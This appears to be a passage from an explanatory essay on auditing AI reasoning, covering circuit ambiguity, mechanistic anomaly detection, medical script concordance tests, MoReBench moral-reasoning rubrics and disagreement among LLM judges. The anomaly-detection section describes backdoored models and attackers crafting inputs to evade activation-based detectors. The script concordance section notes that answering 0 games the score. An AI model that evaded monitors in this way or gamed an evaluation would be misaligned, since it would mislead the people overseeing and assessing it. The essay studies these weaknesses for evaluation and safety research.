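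The auditor could instead report all the explanations that fit the evidence and certify only what they have in common. The explanations need to agree only on the property being audited. If the remaining explanations for 16/64 are that the network divides by 16 or that it halves four times, the auditor can certify that its method is valid without knowing which one it uses. If the network might also be deleting the sixes, the auditor can't certify this, because that method is invalid.

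This is the most useful of the three replies for judging validity, but the hardest to carry out, because nobody can list every explanation of a large model. In audits by He and colleagues, a single claim had up to 10²⁶ possible sets of heads. As a practical substitute, Mahale proposes that a provider declare all the defensible settings, run the analysis with each, and report how often the most common statement appears. A regulator that tolerated 20 per cent disagreement would accept the statement if it appeared at least 80 per cent of the time. In Mahale's study it appeared 41.1 per cent of the time, so the provider could not file it.

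Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the provider could raise the percentage by declaring many variants of a favourable setting. Mahale requires a citation for each setting, which limits this but doesn't prevent it. Even if the analyses agree, the statement could still be false, as the identical statements from very large circuits illustrate.

### Practising on networks with a known mechanism

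Researchers can test their methods on networks built to use a known mechanism. For example, Tracr translates a written program into a network's weights, so researchers can compare the circuit a method finds with the intended one. Chen and colleagues object that this scoring assumes there is only one correct circuit.

Makou and colleagues avoided that assumption by testing whether their method could distinguish two mechanisms. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to follow two rules. Depending on the cue, the network had to either copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the queried token or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of pairs. Before searching for circuits, they disabled components directly and confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components in six of the trained networks. Their method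 then detected the difference in all six.

This makes it less likely that their method missed a large difference between rare and common tokens in the Pythia models. It could still have missed a small one, because their test could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. An auditor who relied on such a calibration would have to argue that the mechanism leaves as clear a difference in a large model as the built-in one did in a small network. The auditor can't check this directly, because nobody knows the large model's mechanism. A failed calibration is easier to generalize, since a method that misses a deliberately built-in mechanism deserves little trust when the mechanism is unknown.

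Training a model to behave in a certain way doesn't determine how it will produce that behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned one like "Bob". On some topics the models never learned the faulty rule. On the others, the researchers knew which rule the answers followed but not how the models implemented it.

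### Flagging an unusual case

Johnston and colleagues built these models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea they credit to a 2022 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The auditor collects trusted cases, in which the model is believed to work normally, and checks whether the model handles a new case the same way. The auditor can do this without a description of the mechanism.

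The detectors were trained on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested on telling the two kinds of prompt apart on hard questions with new names. One detector measured how far the model's activations were from their average on the trusted cases, allowing for how much they normally vary. On average the detectors beat chance, and they did best on arithmetic, but none worked for every model and task. For Llama on the other topics, average AUROC was always below 0.8 and often close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

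In an earlier version of the test, the detectors were probably responding to an unfamiliar name as well as to the faulty rule. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice, and every anomalous one contained the name Bob. When Johnston and colleagues used 32 names instead, detection became harder for most tasks.

An attacker can also evade detectors based on activations by crafting inputs that make harmful behaviour produce normal-looking activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore make many small random changes to the model's parameters. After each change, they measure how well the model still predicts the answers to the trusted cases and its own original answer to the new case. If the new case uses the same mechanism as the trusted cases, these measurements should rise and fall together. A low correlation marks the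 new case as anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. AUROC was consistently at least 0.98 for language models, even when the attacker had disguised the activations. They argue that a hidden behaviour must depend on parameters that can change without affecting normal performance, because otherwise ordinary testing would probably reveal it. This argument applies to backdoors, which are separate from the model's ordinary work, but not to a bad method that the model uses all the time.

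The detector still needs some criterion for what counts as the same mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an auditor doesn't need a full description of each mechanism, but must be confident about where one ends and another begins. The disagreements over circuits show how difficult that can be.

Even a perfect detector would establish only whether the model had handled a case in its usual way. Suppose an auditor chose 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98 as trusted cases because the model reduced all four correctly. If the model had done so by striking out the shared digits, the detector would treat that method as normal, pass 16/65 when the model wrongly reduced it to 1/5, and flag a fraction that the model reduced by division. To keep digit striking out of the trusted set, the auditor would need to know how the model had reached those four answers.

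## Judging reasoning where experts disagree

Anyone who knows arithmetic can see that striking out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid. In medicine or ethics, competent people can read the same reasoning and disagree about whether it is any good. An auditor can compare the reasoning with a panel's opinions or with experts' written criteria, but the result depends on which experts the auditor asked.

### Unknown, plural and absent standards

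Experts may disagree because a correct path exists but nobody knows it yet. For example, mathematicians may disagree about whether an unproved conjecture is true, but they agree on what would count as a proof. Two doctors may disagree about whether a lump is cancerous until a biopsy shows which of them was right.

Other questions have several defensible paths, but experts can still share a standard for judging them. A man with a slow-growing prostate tumour might reasonably choose surgery or regular monitoring, depending on how much he minds the side effects of surgery and the risk of waiting. Doctors who prefer different options can still agree that a recommendation that ignored his age would be poor.

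On some questions, experts share no standard for judging reasoning. Suppose a lie would spare a dying patient distress. A strict Kantian thinks lying is wrong whatever its consequences, while a utilitarian thinks only the consequences matter. They disagree about what counts as a reason, so learning more about the patient may not bring them closer to agreement.

A six-to-four vote among experts could arise in any of these situations, so an auditor has to find out why they disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied why physicians disagree about whether AI models' responses in a medical test meet written criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases, although usually only two of them judged each case. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20 per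 cent chance to about 39 per cent. Physicians disagreed no more on questions where medicine is uncertain than on questions with no uncertainty, perhaps because they easily agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty.

Some of the disagreement therefore came from missing facts that someone could supply, but this explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained very little, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

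### Marking against a panel of doctors

Medical schools have used script concordance tests for decades to examine students on uncertain cases. The name comes from a theory that experienced doctors store what they know about each illness as a "script", which comes to mind when a patient fits it. Each item describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a piece of information. The student rates how the new information affects the suggestion, from −2 (much less likely or appropriate) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more).

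There is no single best answer, as *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* explains. A panel of experts takes the test first, and the examiner calculates

credit for an answer = experts who chose it ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer.

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that the patient's oxygen level is normal. Ten experts answer as follows.

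| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6, or about 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6, or 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6, or 0.5 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

Under this key, the experts' average score is about 0.77. If they had split five to five between −1 and 0, either answer would earn full credit. The key allows several defensible answers, but it also gives 0.17 to an answer that one expert may have chosen by misreading the question.

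An examiner could instead give credit only for the most popular answer, so the answer 0, which three experts chose, would earn nothing. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, note that different scoring methods reflect different interpretations of what the test measures.

The test covers one step of reasoning, the interpretation of new evidence, and students don't have to explain their answers. A student who chose −1 because they had confused oxygen with blood pressure would still get full credit.

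In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 of these items, drawn from ten sets of medical questions, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8 per cent. GPT-4o scored 63.9, o1-preview 58.2, DeepSeek R1 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1 per cent. Models built for reasoning matched or beat the students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

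The models scored much lower on the script concordance test than they usually do on multiple-choice medical tests. The gap means little, because even a panel member rarely scores 100 per cent on a script concordance test. Comparing the models with doctors who answered the same items is more informative, although all these models are now old.

McCoy and colleagues found that the models were overconfident, choosing extreme answers too often and changing their answers in response to new information that should have changed nothing. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible. This fits an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, in which o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, a model without that training. But o3, which also had that training, came first in the published study.

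### Whether agreement shows good reasoning

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), a guide to writing the tests, says that people infer good use of information from high agreement with the panel. Critics can object that the score measures only agreement. If a recent trial had overturned what the panel believed, a student who answered according to the trial would lose marks. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, states that its scores reflect aggregated expert opinion and not a single external standard.

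Students can also exploit the scoring. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that answering 0 to every item inflates a student's score. Test writers could include fewer items for which 0 is the panel's most common answer, but the test might then no longer represent the subject properly. This complicates McCoy and colleagues' finding, because a developer could make a model look less overconfident by training it to answer 0 more often, without improving its judgement.

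The score also depends on who sits on the panel. In *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, researchers marked the same 985 French students' answers to 30 items against different panels.

| Panel | Median score, 20 members | Median score, 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 69.1 | 68.4 |
| Less experienced physicians | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| Experienced physicians | 65.4 | 62.5 |

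The students agreed most with the doctors closest to them in training. With panels of 20, the choice of panel changed the median student's score by 3.7 points, almost as much as the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. A different panel might have raised or lowered both models' scores together, leaving their order unchanged. But if the pass mark had been 67, the choice of panel could have determined whether the median student passed.

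Defenders of the test can reply that scores rise with training. Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016), in *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, tested 159 students at one university. Pre-clinical students averaged 51.6 per cent and clinical students 63.4 per cent. If the panel's answers were arbitrary, students would have no reason to move towards them as they learned more medicine.

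This is a fair reply to the claim that the score measures only conformity, but it doesn't show that the panel reasons well, because medical training passes on shared habits and mistakes as well as knowledge. To separate the knowledge from the rest, researchers would need cases where a biopsy, a post-mortem or other evidence besides opinion later settled the answer. They could then check whether people who agreed with the panel were right more often. This would work where the right answer was unknown at the time, but not where several answers were defensible.

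The same model can look very different under another marking method. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, discusses a widely reported study that compared o1-preview with physicians on other clinical reasoning tasks. In its most quoted result, the AI scored 89 per cent and the physicians 34 per cent. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that the marking rubric adds points over 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that lists everything it can think of then earns most of the points, while a doctor who names only the tests the patient needs can't score on as many items. These tasks differ from script concordance items, so o1-preview could do well on one and poorly on the other without contradiction. But neither result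 alone would justify saying that the model reasons better or worse than doctors.

### Criteria for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) uses rubrics to judge reasoning about moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, it checks whether the model's trace contains what experts think good reasoning should contain and avoids what they think it shouldn't. It doesn't mark the model's verdict, because many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer.

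The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a sign of care. In others, an AI model has to act, for instance by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria. For each scenario, one of them wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point, and gave each a nonzero weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert could then add or edit criteria, and the research team reviewed the result. The process produced 23,018 criteria, fewer than a tenth of which had negative weights.

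A trace scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. One formula that fits this description adds the absolute weights of the positive criteria the trace meets and the negative criteria it avoids, divides by the total absolute weight, and multiplies by 100. If a rubric had four criteria weighted +3, +2, +1 and −3, the total would be 9, and a trace that missed only the +2 criterion would score 7/9 of 100, or about 78.

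Two experts who checked the same traces against the same criteria agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. An open model, GPT-oss-120b, then checked the traces of 14 models on 500 scenarios. The table shows the share of criteria that the traces satisfied, by meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one.

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
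|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 24.2% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helping the person or agent to act | 16.1% | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 7.9% | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models were good at avoiding harm and worst at weighing considerations against one another. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't connect the students' reliance on the tutors with the risk that they would play worse in their next tournament. GPT-5-mini did. (The paper's prose gives lower averages for some rows than its own table, whose figures appear here.)

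Good reasoning may still get a low score. The developers had experts write traces of about 500 words for 30 scenarios. These were meant to be good but averaged only 0.53 to 0.55, where a perfect trace gets 1. The comparison between models is also uneven because companies such as OpenAI release only summaries of their models' traces.

Longer traces tend to meet more criteria, so the developers also report a score corrected for length, which is the average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. If one model averages 60 with 3,000 characters and another averages 50 with 2,000, the first leads before the correction, but afterwards it has 20 and the other has 25. In the actual results, the largest model had the highest uncorrected score in none of the five model families, but it had the highest corrected score in four of them. The correction favors shorter traces,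 and experts could disagree about whether brevity makes moral reasoning better.

### Opposite conclusions and rival theories

The developers wanted the rubrics to be fair to people who reach different conclusions. One group of experts wrote a good trace for each of the 30 scenarios, arguing for a conclusion the developers had picked at random. Another group wrote traces arguing for the opposite conclusion. The two sets scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The developers conclude that the rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another.

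The test can't support that conclusion. If every rubric strongly favoured one side, the two averages would still be about equal. The developers assigned the sides at random, so each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the time. A better test would measure the difference between the two traces' scores within each scenario, or ask whoever wrote each rubric which conclusion they preferred and check whether it scored higher.

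In a separate set of 150 scenarios, the benchmark requires the model to reason within an assigned ethical theory, with 30 scenarios for each of five rival theories. Experts wrote the criteria for each scenario strictly from the assigned theory's point of view.

- Kantian deontology judges acts by duties that apply to everyone.
- Benthamite act utilitarianism judges each act by how much happiness it produces.
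- Aristotelian virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do.
- Scanlonian contractualism looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
- Gauthierian contractarianism looks for rules that self-interested people would agree to.

Models scored highest on deontology (65.9 per cent on average) and utilitarianism (64.8), and lower on virtue ethics (58.0) and contractarianism (56.7). The developers interpret this as a bias towards the first two theories, possibly because they appear more often in academic writing or because of how companies train models. But each theory has its own scenarios and criteria, so the criteria for virtue ethics may be harder to meet.

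These scores don't show which theory is right. They replace a question that has no agreed standard with five questions that each have one, and a trace that scores well on the utilitarian criteria may score badly on the Kantian ones.

### When someone else writes the rubric

The main set of MoReBench scenarios doesn't specify a moral theory, so the rubric's author decides what matters. More than 80 per cent of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The second expert's review can catch oversights, but it doesn't show what that person would have written alone. Similarly, *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, reports 93.9 per cent agreement between experts on whether its rubrics are valid, but an expert who accepts a colleague's rubric might still have written a different one.

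Experiments with models suggest that the choices a rubric's author makes matter a good deal. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three independently generated rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics had almost the same average length, about 10.4 criteria, and divided the weight between topics in nearly the same way. Yet the score of a given piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgements with the same rubric. A consistent score from repeated judgements is therefore little evidence that another rubric would give the same score.

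In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by other models. With a shared rubric, the correlation between the judges' scores for DeepSeek-R1's writing averaged 0.64. When each judge first recalled what it knew about the subject and then wrote its own rubric, the correlation fell to 0.43. Song and colleagues argue that the judges had agreed before mainly because they all rewarded fluency and neat formatting. Some of the drop must come from the judges measuring different things.

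One example is a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. Using the shared rubric, the judges praised its polish and gave it more than 9 out of 10. None of them accounted for China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of this kind. When each judge wrote its own rubric, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 because of the ban, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges' initial agreement had hidden a factual error, so their later disagreement was an improvement.

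Song and colleagues report that separate rubrics increased agreement on educational and academic writing, where professional standards exist, and slightly reduced it on literature. This is expected if knowledge increases agreement among judges only where the field has settled on a standard. But the increases are hard to reconcile with the overall fall in agreement unless it dropped sharply on other kinds of writing.

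Model-written rubrics can also reward different things from expert-written ones. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), researchers changed responses to meet a model-written criterion they had failed. Between 82 and 87 per cent of these changes were irrelevant to the expert's rubric. A developer who used model-written rubrics to improve a model might see its score rise steadily while an expert saw little difference. Deciding whether two rubrics require the same thing also takes judgement. For *RubricBench* (2026), experts checked whether 200 model-written criteria had a match in a human-written rubric, and agreed with the matching program 79 per cent of the time.

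Clarifying a rubric may make language-model judges agree more with one another but not with people, as *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found. The judges in that study had a more definite standard to apply, but not necessarily the one people were using.

Researchers could measure how much human authors differ by having several experts independently write rubrics for the same dilemma, then scoring the same traces with each rubric. Until someone does this for a benchmark such as MoReBench, a high score means that a trace matches what one author and one reviewer asked for. A marking scheme for a proof also reflects its author's choices about partial credit, but mathematicians generally agree on whether a finished proof is valid, and formal checking can often settle disagreements.

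Two experts can score reasoning about a moral dilemma in opposite ways without either making a mistake. In the example of the friend's unappealing meal, one trace considers only the friend's feelings and another considers only honesty. An expert who gives feelings a weight of 3 and honesty a weight of 1 would score the traces 75 and 25, while an expert with the opposite weights would score them 25 and 75. No further fact about the meal or the friend would show which expert had chosen the right weights.
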